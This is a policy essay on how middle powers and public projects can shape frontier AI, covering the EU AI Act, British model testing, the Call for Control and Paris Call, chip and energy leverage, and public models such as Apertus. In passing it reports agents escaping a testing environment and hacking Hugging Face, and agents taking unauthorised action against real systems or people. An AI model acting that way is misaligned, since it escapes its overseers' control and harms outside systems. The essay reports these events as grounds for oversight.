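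Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

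By December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to show whether it would use the strongest of them against a leading American company. Withdrawing a model would hurt its developer and the European hospitals and factories that relied on it, and could provoke American retaliation. The EU has already given way on other parts of the Act. In May 2026 its negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that could affect people's safety or fundamental rights, until December 2027 or August 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The delay does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, but American companies may well conclude that European deadlines are negotiable.

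The Act also generally exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. An accident like that can happen before a company has sold anything in Europe, so a law that works through sales has limited power to prevent it.

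### When European rules apply elsewhere

Supporters of the EU's AI Act hope it will also protect people outside Europe through what the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". This happens when a company changes its product to satisfy the EU, then sells that version everywhere because making two would cost more.

Whether this works for AI depends on what a company has to change. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph (2026) that the EU's data-protection law spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, and then gained nothing from keeping a weaker system for other countries. Under the AI Act, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the extra documents, which cost little compared with training the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may require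 changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) is more optimistic and argues that the safety measures in the code of practice all apply to the model, so companies that sign the code will in practice follow it worldwide.

Suppose the Commission found that a model gave too much help with biological weapons. The developer could retrain the model, which would make it safer for everyone. It could also filter only the European service, which would cost less but do little even for Europeans, since a disease engineered in another country could still reach them. The Brussels effect is therefore most likely where the Commission insists on changes to the weights, which are the changes companies have most reason to resist.

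A company can also keep its product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta did not offer Europeans its Llama models that could interpret images, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. A developer that expected strict treatment from the Commission might sell its best model only to Americans for six months, and the EU would have leverage over that model only afterward.

### Testing with the company's consent

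Britain has put more effort into testing models than into regulating them. Specialists at its AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, test whether a model can attack a computer network, act outside its developer's control or help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They also try to get round the model's safeguards. If they find a problem before release, the developer has time to fix it.

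There is evidence that testing works and gives governments information they would not get from companies' sales material. In 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of them led to fixes. In July 2026 the institute reported nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues. Two frontier developers published similar accounts of their own tests that month.

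But no British law obliges a developer to hand over a model, and the institute cannot delay a release. The company decides whether the institute's testers get the model weeks or days before launch, whether they can test it with the safeguards switched off, and whether they can read its intermediate reasoning. Companies have reasons to agree to testing, since they get free expertise, including governments' secret knowledge about weapons, and can tell customers that the government has examined the product. Those reasons would be weakest when a company suspected that a test would go badly, or when a rival was about to release something better. The institute also has to consider that a company it embarrasses in public may give it less access next time.

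Testers need nobody's permission to download and examine an open-weight model, but by then it is too late for the developer to recall it.

Other governments have noticed the weakness. Finland and Estonia want the EU to have an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. They also asked for investment in European frontier models, as a foundation for Europe's influence over AI. Hungary has proposed a team of evaluators with security clearance, and national contact points that developers could call if they lost control of a model. Britain is considering a law that would make companies report serious incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). This would usefully supplement voluntary testing, because a company would have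 to tell the government about a serious failure even if it had refused to let the institute test the model.

### The Call for Control

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, wanted many leaders to make the same demands at once. On 21 September 2026 they launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which has three parts:

1. **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
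2. **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation.
3. **UN members** should explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross certain levels of capability.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency can inspect nuclear plants because governments signed treaties allowing it to. The Call is much weaker. It is not binding, creates no agency and does not say which capabilities would trigger a meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Straits Times'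 *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that it also does not ask companies to slow down. Its first demand, mandatory testing, needs a law behind it, since a test is mandatory only if someone can punish a company for skipping it.

Reports differ on how many countries have signed the Call. The text at launch carried 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), listed these as 22 leaders from 20 countries. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission, which suggests that one more had joined. A higher figure of 31, from October, is the number of countries whose leaders attended a meeting about the Call,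 some of which may not have signed.

The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and the Netherlands, as well as non-democracies such as the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, where companies build almost all frontier models, did not sign at launch. Neither did Britain, which has the best-known testing institute, South Korea, which makes most of the memory for AI chips, or France, Japan and India.

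Diplomacy of this kind has to work indirectly. If enough governments ask for the same test, a company can satisfy them all by running it once, and will find it harder to dismiss the request as eccentric. Officials who have agreed on what counts as a serious incident can also act faster when one happens. None of this forces a developer or a great power to agree, and governments can end up signing joint statements instead of passing the laws that would.

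The leaders met online on 28 October, a date that caleaeuropeana.ro's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) takes from a post by Romania's foreign minister. According to the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul, Støre reported a consensus that governments could not ignore the warnings about AI. Experts from interested countries are to study how to make its use safer and discuss possible international mechanisms.

### Bringing in the companies

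France had stayed out of the Call, but on 9 November President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting that included some of the missing parties. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the leaders of Britain, Japan, Canada, Norway and Finland took part, along with the American treasury secretary and executives from seven AI companies. The meeting produced the Paris Call, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed.

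The companies promised to tell the public about their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models and set up ways to shut them down. Companies, governments and researchers agreed to work on a common evaluation method and to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Evaluators would look at cyberattacks, nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays when AI causes large-scale harm.

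This is more specific than the September text, and it matters that developers signed it. But *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked means of enforcement. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to supervising models. If they do, "a common method" may leave each state free to continue as before.

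In a later message to a UN summit in Barbados, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before entering a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. If the EU, Canada and Japan all made the principles a condition of sale, a developer could no longer avoid them by withdrawing only from Europe. Backing diplomacy with law in this way would give the promises some force, and would be more useful than collecting more signatures.

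The Barbados summit ended by asking UN members to start discussing a framework for managing AI's risks. On 1 December, several EU ministers also called for a global agreement. Hungary's technology minister said the EU should speak with one voice and initiate the agreement, while his German counterpart said Europe had to catch up in building advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, citing Politico. These calls to begin negotiations came more than ten weeks after Støre and Stubb made theirs.

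### Certifying deals between rivals

Middle powers could be useful in such negotiations because they are not the main rivals. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that the United States and China cannot credibly check each other's AI capabilities or promises. Nobody can verify these by reading a model's weights, so people have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure, and whoever runs these gains influence.

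Tran compares this with drug regulation. Regulators approve drugs without knowing exactly how every one works, because companies have to run clinical trials and report side effects afterwards. A country that both Washington and Beijing trusted could run an equivalent process for AI. Tran's candidates are "technological swing states", middle powers with technical ability and close ties to both sides, such as South Korea, Singapore and India.

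She says such states can delay commitments to keep their options open, align with each power on selected issues, or translate between the two powers' rules so that both can accept a common standard. Only translating and certifying would change what the developers do. Delay and selective alignment mainly protect the swing state. Singapore, for example, could keep buying American chips and Chinese models for years without making either country's AI any safer.

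Arms control offers a precedent for the technical side of that work. In 2007 Britain and Norway began studying how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country was dismantling a warhead without learning how to build one. They developed a device that measured radiation from a closed container and showed only whether it held weapons-grade plutonium. AI inspectors would face a similar problem. China would not let foreign inspectors copy its best model, but it might accept a check that showed only how much computing a training run had used.

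A certificate is useful only if both sides accept it. The United States might doubt a Singaporean inspector whose country trades heavily with China, and China might doubt a South Korean whose country depends on American troops. The inspectors would also need engineers as skilled as those whose work they were checking. The rivals may also prefer to deal with each other directly. On 20 September 2026, the day before the Call for Control, senior American and Chinese leaders pledged further talks on AI safety. A broker would be most useful if those talks reached an agreement in principle and then stalled over how to verify compliance.

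### Lithography machines, memory chips and electricity

Middle powers that control supply-chain chokepoints have more coercive leverage. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, points out that withholding ASML's machines could cut any country off from advanced chips. A government might threaten to hold back such goods until the US guaranteed access to American models, or until developers let foreign testers examine each model before release.

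How quickly the threat would hurt depends on the product.

| What a country could hold back | Main suppliers | Effect on American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML in the Netherlands | Slow, because chipmakers can keep using the machines they have, though these need parts and servicing |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Faster, because each new AI chip needs it |
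| Electricity and sites for data centres | Canada, Norway and others | Limited to companies that need imported power or foreign sites |

A Dutch ban on ASML's sales, if aimed at Californian companies such as OpenAI, would harm Taiwan first. ASML sells to chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia. Nvidia then sells those chips to the companies that run data centres. The American government could also interrupt ASML's production, because ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego.

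According to Brookings, Washington could also respond by attaching licence conditions to advanced chips, tightening the terms for foreign users of American cloud services, pressing countries through their security ties, or using its national-security import law against foreign semiconductors and chip-making equipment. Brookings recommends that middle powers prepare by stockpiling chips, buying from several suppliers and making sure they can move their software between cloud companies.

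Recent disputes show how such threats can backfire. In March 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario put a 25% surcharge on the electricity it sold to three American states, in protest at American tariffs. The next day Donald Trump threatened to double the tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium, and Ontario suspended the surcharge within hours. Liu cites Japan, which restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers, so Japan damaged a relationship its influence depended on.

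China did better in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and motors. Some foreign car factories soon had to stop work, and that summer the United States lifted its restrictions on selling chip-design software to China as part of a trade deal. China's success suggests that Washington will make concessions to secure a vital input. But China does not rely on American troops for its defence, as South Korea does, and it could survive a long trade dispute better than the Netherlands.

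Brookings concludes that middle powers should remind Washington that each side depends on the other, which gives both a reason for restraint, rather than use their position to apply pressure. Liu similarly wants coalitions in which each country makes a different part of a product, so that no member can easily coerce the rest. This is sensible advice for protecting access, since the American government already has an interest in steady supplies of memory. It is much less useful to a government that wants safety terms, because a reminder gives Washington no new reason to impose tests on its own companies.

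Democracies may influence developers more by offering them something than by withholding it. Norway could sell a developer cheap hydroelectric power on condition that Norwegian or British testers could examine the models it ran there. The developer would refuse if Canada offered similar power without conditions, so the countries with spare electricity would have to agree on terms first. They would also have to decide what they wanted most, because a government that uses its leverage to guarantee access to models cannot use the same leverage to improve safety.

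### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Most governments have not yet done enough to find out how much influence they have. Schwab and colleagues read the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty middle-power jurisdictions, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Together, these provisions would let a government track a danger from the first warning to the accident report.

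Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas, and eleven had them in all four, but only five had more than one provision in every area. Only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, so a regulator might have to argue about whether they covered a given model. The clearest definitions were in strategies and guidance, where they had the least legal effect.

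Outside the EU, the duties also apply mostly to businesses that use AI, such as banks or online platforms, rather than to the developers who could change frontier models, because existing regulators already supervised those businesses. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Prohibitions covered uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities, so a regulator usually has to wait for someone to misuse it. Britain's difficulty is common, since nearly all the bodies that evaluate models had no power to act on their findings.

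Schwab and colleagues counted the provisions governments have written but did not measure how well they work. One strict duty that a regulator enforces could matter more than ten that it ignores. Their working paper also predates the Call for Control and the Paris Call, but it still points to an obvious way for the signatories of both to prove they are serious. Most of them could turn their existing guidance into law without waiting for a treaty. Kenya and Nigeria are already drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties on developers.

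### Is outside regulation worth the trouble?

Anton Leicht thinks these efforts are mostly a mistake. As Schwab and colleagues describe his argument, middle powers' attempts to constrain frontier developers through their own laws were always marginal and are now counterproductive. The EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He argues that no international agreement can bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as vital. Europe could once regulate American technology companies because few politicians in Washington paid attention, but that is no longer the case. He wants middle powers to concentrate on how their own people and businesses use AI.

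Washington is now paying attention, and a government that annoys it over a minor rule may find it less willing to help when that government needs access to a model. A middle power that depends on American AI could lose more from such a quarrel than it gained from the rule.

But rules on use cannot achieve everything he wants from them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on the training data and safety training its developer chose. If it can, people can generate them wherever the model is available. A Danish regulator can prosecute someone who makes such an image, but only the developer can make the model unable to produce it. The same is true of help with biological weapons, where punishing the user afterwards would do little to make up for the harm.

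Greater attention brings allies as well as opponents. OpenAI has asked for an American law with independent audits, and several developers promised in Paris to allow outside evaluation. A European or Canadian law that requires what a company has already promised is harder for that company to attack as foreign interference, and it would still apply if the company changed its mind. The weak record outside the EU does not show that binding duties fail, because almost no other middle power has tried them.

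This reply is much stronger for some rules than for others. No middle power has yet made a leading American developer hold back a model that the White House wanted released, and Leicht has good reason to doubt that one could. A duty to report serious incidents would require far less of developers. It wouldn't delay products and would expose few trade secrets, and it would give governments outside the United States early warnings that they now receive only if the company chooses to send them.

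## The case for community-oriented AI

A company that has to report every serious accident still decides for itself what kind of AI to build. Some critics think the main mistake is the kind companies choose. Developers are racing to make machines that don't need people, and these critics think a democracy would gain little by winning that race, leaving it or regulating it. They want democracies to pay for AI that helps people work and make decisions together.

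*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu et al., 2021) made this case a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its seven authors include the economists Daron Acemoglu, who has since won a Nobel prize, and Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research. Microsoft was financing OpenAI at the time, so some of them were criticising a project their employer was funding.

### Replacing people or working with them

Siddarth and colleagues accept that deep learning is useful. They object to the leading companies' goal of using it to build systems that match people, work without them and then surpass them. OpenAI's mission statement, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

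Their economic argument is about the inventions this goal encourages. New technology takes some tasks away from workers and creates others, as when cars put stable hands out of work but created jobs for mechanics. In the United States, the two effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, and workers' share of income held steady. Since then, machines have taken over tasks faster than new tasks have appeared. Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality.

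They think that aiming for human-level performance makes this worse. A phone system about as good as a call-centre worker can take her job while saving the company very little, so hardly anyone gains. By contrast, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, a task people do badly, and gives medical researchers more to work with. The contrast is persuasive, but a company can hardly build a system that far exceeds people at their own jobs without first building one that roughly matches them. They also acknowledge that the wage figures mostly reflect robots and older software, so the figures are grounds for concern about language models but don't show what those models have done.

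Siddarth and colleagues also think that intelligence is collective and that the companies misunderstand it. A surgeon's skill depends on her teachers, nurses and instruments, and on centuries of other people's discoveries. A machine that acts alone misses the corrections people would make. It may then maximise a number that only roughly measures what its makers wanted, as Facebook's software did when it increased "engagement" by spreading outrage.

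Later developments have weakened one claim in this part of the argument and supported another. The paper questioned whether intelligence was a single quality that could apply to every problem, and general-purpose models have since become good at tasks as different as coding and chemistry. But the OpenAI agents that escaped from a testing environment in July 2026 were the kind of autonomous system the paper had warned about.

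They expect the pursuit of autonomy to concentrate power, because engineers who want to build a system that needs no one else have little reason to involve other people. They estimate that the $1 billion Microsoft invested in a single year in OpenAI's development of GPT-3, when OpenAI had about 150 employees, was roughly as much money per person as the Soviet Union's planning agency directed in 1975. They argue that Soviet planning failed because a few officials could not know what everyone else needed, and that a few engineers cannot know it either.

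The comparison to Soviet central planning goes too far, since Soviet factories had to follow the plan and nobody has to use a chatbot. But the concentration it was meant to criticize has continued, and five American companies now own most of the world's AI compute.

### Why winning or regulating the race would not be enough

Siddarth and colleagues call the contest between the West and China false. They point out that China's social credit system can limit people's access to schools and transport, but that Western companies also use opaque software to decide who gets a job, a loan or insurance. In their view, whichever side won, a small technical elite would run systems that most people could not question. They understate the difference between the two sides, because an American whose bank refuses her a loan can sue it or vote for a stricter law, while a Uyghur in Xinjiang can do neither.

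The authors support rules on safety and bias, and taxes to share the profits, for as long as companies build this sort of AI. But they doubt that these measures can solve the underlying problem, and compare them to diversifying the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France. They think withdrawal would not go far enough either, because a country also needs a better kind of technology to build.

They call their alternative "digital plurality". They refuse to name one correct path, because choosing it for everyone would repeat the mistake, but the projects they favour share three commitments. *Complementarity* means that technology adds to what people and institutions can do. *Participation* means that people help decide what a system is for, as well as helping it achieve that purpose. *Mutualism* means that separate projects build on one another, as programmers do with open-source software.

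Research of this kind has succeeded before. In the 1960s the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who wanted a "symbiosis" of people and computers, funded the American military network that grew into the internet. Douglas Engelbart, who wanted to augment human intellect, demonstrated the mouse and on-screen windows in 1968.

However, technology that starts out decentralised may not stay that way. Google and Facebook grew on the open internet, and Facebook connected people before it became one of the authors' main examples of harm. The boundary between helping and replacing people also moves. In 2021 the authors gave Copilot, a tool that suggested code to a human programmer, as an example of AI that works with people, but today's coding agents do much of that programmer's work.

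### Superintelligent institutions and the goal of AGI

Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reported a November 2025 talk in which Weyl restated the argument. He said superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies and religions can do things that no individual can. He argued that AI can extend the relationships within these institutions, but that engineers make it dangerous and less useful when they separate it from people. It becomes dangerous because it loses the feedback that would keep it stable, and less useful because it does not fit into anyone's work. He gave the example of *kaizen*, a Japanese system in which factory workers learn enough about the wider production process to improve their own part of it.

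Weyl thinks it hardly matters whether East or West wins the AI race. He compared it to a race towards a wall, in which the winner is the driver who swerves. That comparison works if each driver can hit only his own wall. But if an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm everyone, Germany gains little by leaving the race while California stays in it. The people who signed the October 2025 statement also define superintelligence more narrowly than Weyl does. They fear a machine that could outthink every institution on his list, and his broader definition does not make that machine any less likely.

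*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, written by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) for their fellow researchers, argues that the term "AGI" creates a false impression of agreement. One laboratory may use it for a system that learns as a child does, and another for a system that can run an office. Because the goal is vague, both can claim progress without saying what result would prove them wrong. Definitions of AGI also contain value judgments that look like technical choices. OpenAI's definition, for example, measures success by paid work.

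They also worry that a goal can become popular because it attracts money. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades while industry invested heavily in "expert systems", which followed hand-written rules. If nearly everyone pursues AGI in the same way, the field could now be overlooking something just as important.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to set specific goals, try several approaches and involve a wider range of people. A health ministry that took this advice might pay for a system to detect one cancer earlier, then check whether patients lived longer. Its success would be far easier to judge than progress towards AGI. But the unifying goal they suggest, if the field needs one, is "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI. An unclear definition also doesn't make the technology less powerful. Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit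 software flaws whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is software for large online discussions, and supporters of plurality often cite Taiwan's use of it. Developers in Seattle created it, and Taiwanese volunteers and officials used it in 2015 to discuss how to regulate the taxi company Uber. It works in four steps:

1. Participants write short statements about a question that the organisers have chosen.
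2. Other participants vote to agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to a statement, so they have little opportunity to start a quarrel.
3. The software compares everyone's votes, places people who voted alike near one another on a map, and divides them into groups.
4. It then looks for statements that every group tends to support.

To do this, Polis multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, after a small adjustment for groups with few votes. Suppose 300 participants like Uber and 100 side with the taxi drivers. If 90% of Uber's supporters and 10% of the taxi drivers' supporters want the government to leave Uber alone, the statement has the support of 70% of all participants but scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If 65% of each group think every driver needs insurance, overall support is only 65%, but the score is higher, at 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42. A large group therefore can't put its favourite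 demand at the top just by outvoting a small one, and people who want their statement to do well have to write something their opponents can accept.

In the Uber discussion, supporters and opponents of the company agreed on matters such as safety and insurance. The government later created a new category of taxi that passengers could book through an app.

Weyl calls such tools a kind of vaccine against polarisation. The Uber case supports the more modest claim that people who disagree about a company can agree on some practical rules for it. The participants were volunteers, so they may have been more interested in compromise than other Taiwanese. The government was also free to ignore them.

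Polis needs only simple statistics and a cheap computer, so any democracy could use it without relying on an American company. That simplicity also means it can't replace frontier AI for most of the jobs people want done, such as reading medical scans, though it could help Canadians agree on how hospitals should use AI.

### What makes AI public

A treasury that wanted to support plurality might not know where to send the money. Public AI is easier to fund. Tarkowski and Sieker (2026), in *European Public AI*, a policy brief for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, set three conditions for it:

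- **Access:** everyone can use it on equal terms, for example through open licences and open standards.
- **Purpose:** it serves public goals and fills gaps that companies leave.
- **Control:** the public oversees it, funds it or operates it directly.

Meta's downloadable models give people access but no control. A ministry's chatbot may serve a public purpose, but if it runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI can raise the price or withdraw the model. Tarkowski and Sieker want governments to apply the three conditions to every part of AI, from computing centres and data to software and finished applications. Otherwise a state could spend billions on computers that mostly run private companies' products.

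Advocates of community-oriented AI describe AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will be large but gradual, and they start from what citizens need rather than from what rivals are building. According to Open Future's summary of its *European Public AI Policy Brief* (2026), governments should also be willing to conclude that AI is the wrong answer to a particular problem. If Aschenbrenner or Amodei is right about how fast AI will change the world, this approach is much too slow.

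*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more commercial plan. Middle powers would combine their national laboratories and companies, such as Spain's supercomputing centre and France's Mistral, into one "Public AI Company". This company would train shared models, and each national partner would adapt them to its own language and run them in its own data centres. The paper compares the partners to national airlines that fly the same Airbus planes.

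| | Tan and colleagues | Tarkowski and Sieker |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the models | A joint company, with national partners that own the versions they adapt | Nobody exclusively, because the models stay permanently open-source |
| Who pays | Governments, through investment, purchases and access to public data and compute, and later customers | Mainly existing EU and national programmes, with private investment in computing centres |
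| Who governs them | Managers who make commercial decisions, with national partners that answer to their own publics | Democratic bodies under public oversight, possibly with citizens taking part |
| What comes first | A small team that offers existing open models to local users | A plan that matches computing centres to particular models |

The plans differ because Tan and colleagues think public laboratories have already failed to turn their models into products that people use. These laboratories have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers but few people with product skills, so hardly anyone uses their publicly funded models. Even Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the French market in 2025. The joint company would therefore begin with ten people working for three months with about $150,000 worth of computing time, and would try to find customers before training an expensive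 model.

That is a sensible way to begin, but Tan and colleagues also claim that a consortium backed by several governments would "immediately become a global contender" among frontier laboratories. They admit in the same document that a $500 million public data centre does not seriously compete with the leaders. Leicht estimates that an allied frontier model would cost $500 billion, which suggests how large the gap is.

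The European brief's proposals also face a funding problem. The EU plans up to five AI gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, and expects public funds to cover only about a third of construction costs. Private investors will want paying customers, who may have little interest in public purposes. Tarkowski and Sieker suggest that each gigafactory serve many smaller users, including public bodies, because Europe has only one company, Mistral, that might use a whole gigafactory's capacity.

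They also want Europe's public models to stay at or near the frontier, though they concede that matching the best commercial models may be neither feasible nor desirable. They hope cheaper methods such as distillation will narrow the gap. But distillation requires a better model to copy, so a publicly owned European model that relied on it would still depend on an American one.

### Apertus after a year

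Switzerland has already built a model that largely meets the conditions for public AI. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that supports the project, says the model comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights), under a licence that allows commercial use. The developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Most open-weight developers, such as Meta and Alibaba, publish much less about their data.

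The developers trained Apertus only on openly available data and tried to remove personal information. If a website's owner had opted out of automated collection, they also removed pages that others had collected from the site before the opt-out. About 40% of the training data is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10% for current AI models. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* puts the number of languages at more than 1,800, including Romansh and Swiss German dialects. A model may still perform poorly in a language if its training data contains little of it.

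The larger model learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its main training run took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token. That is roughly a sixteenth of the threshold at which Schwab and colleagues count a company as a frontier developer. It is also six times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so the treaty would have banned this public project unless it qualified for an exception.

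The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, advertises Apertus as competitive with top open models of the same size. But according to Swissinfo, the original 70-billion-parameter model scored well behind open-weight models of similar size in the initiative's own published tests, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Even Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds services on Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

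An improved version, Apertus 1.5, came out in July 2026. According to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026), it understands images and audio, reasons better and follows instructions more reliably. Artificialy finds that it still trails other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. The developers are already training Apertus 2.0 on thousands of chips and plan to release it in early 2027, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. It will be the largest model they can train on their own machines, so closing the gap after that would probably require more machines.

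Users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, but downloads are a poor measure of use, and the project's community manager knew of only about 70 organisations running the model. Some of these organisations use it for serious work. The canton of Ticino translates official documents with it, including sensitive ones from its migration office. A news site in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Singapore's national AI programme adapted it for South-East Asian languages, partly because researchers could see exactly what data it was trained on.

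### A language and its guardians

Apertus is open to everyone, including people its makers might dislike, but Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, chose to keep more control. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading phrases aloud, and within ten days it had about 300 hours of speech from some 2,500 people. It used the recordings to train software that turns spoken Māori into text.

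Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. Anyone who wants to use them has to ask, and the use should benefit Māori people. Its licence rules out uses such as surveillance and discrimination. By contrast, a police force or an advertising company could download Apertus without permission.

Universal access and community control can conflict, although people often recommend both as alternatives to Silicon Valley. Tarkowski and Sieker allow for both, with some shared data open to all and some restricted to protect a group's rights. Restrictions make sense for a language with few speakers, who may be willing to contribute recordings of their voices to a neighbour's project but not to a foreign company that will sell the result back to them.

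The licence protects only the data Te Hiku holds. A community can refuse to hand over its archive, but it can't easily stop a company from collecting recordings from elsewhere. In 2022, for example, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition system it had trained partly on Māori recordings from the internet.

### When a weaker model is good enough

The obvious objection to all these projects is that their models are worse, since even the best open-weight models trail the closed ones. The developers of Apertus reply that they wanted to provide a foundation that an office or a company could inspect, adapt and run itself, and never meant to compete with frontier companies.

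Tarkowski and Sieker add that many public services do not need extreme amounts of compute. Ticino's migration office, for example, needs to translate accurately in Switzerland's languages and keep personal documents private. Apertus does both well enough that the canton prefers it, and a frontier model's skill at advanced mathematics would not help the office.

Other public services have stricter requirements because residents need correct information, such as the deadline for a tax return, however open a model's training data is. Liip, a Zurich company, tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Its main criterion was that the available sources support every part of an answer, and Apertus 1.5 still lagged behind commercial models on this. One wrong answer, about Zurich's population, was partly due to search software that had picked an outdated source. As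 of September 2026, Liip had not used Apertus in any client's project.

The developers chose to accept some of the lag. Private companies use licensed or secret data that Apertus cannot use, and they learn from millions of conversations with customers. Since September, users of the Swiss company Proton's AI assistant have been able to share anonymised conversations with the Apertus researchers, which should help a little. More compute and staff would help with the rest of the lag, but the project already uses a large share of Switzerland's public computing resources, which researchers in other fields also want.

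### When someone else has a better model

Better public models would still leave a country exposed to other people's frontier systems. If a criminal or a hostile government used a model like Claude Mythos Preview to attack Swiss power stations, Apertus, Polis or a speech recogniser for te reo Māori would be little help in defending them.

Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, argues for the project on narrower security grounds. He says Switzerland cannot be sure of access to foreign AI, as Anthropic's suspension of models in June 2026 showed. With Apertus, Ticino could keep translating documents even if every American supplier cut it off. But this protection covers only work that Apertus already does well.

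Siddarth and colleagues might answer that a country that joins the race becomes less democratic and so loses some of what it hoped to defend. That is a reason to be careful about how to compete, but it doesn't protect the power station. In their view, the lasting solution is for the leading developers to change direction, and neither Switzerland nor New Zealand can make them.

A government can combine these approaches. OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open models in many languages, received nearly €40 million for three years, a tiny fraction of what Leicht's allied frontier model would cost. A country could fund a project like this and still buy American models to defend its networks, or press for safety rules. It is therefore too strong to say that every other response to the race misses the point, because public and community projects are a good use of money even for a government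 that also takes the frontier seriously.

### Who speaks for the community

Someone still has to make the decisions in community-oriented AI, even if "community" sounds more democratic than "company". In Polis, the organisers choose the question and decide whom to invite. Any Swiss citizen can inspect Apertus's training data, but researchers decided what to include and which abilities to improve. Some Māori speakers may disagree with Te Hiku about who should have their recordings.

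Tan and colleagues expect the member governments of a public AI company to favour their own national companies, and cite Gaia-X, a European cloud-computing project that suffered from infighting. They propose letting managers base commercial decisions on customers' needs, avoiding permanent national quotas and planning how to close the company if it fails. These precautions are sensible, but they move decisions away from elected governments. A public AI company that thoroughly protected its managers from politics might be hard to distinguish from an ordinary company with governments as shareholders.

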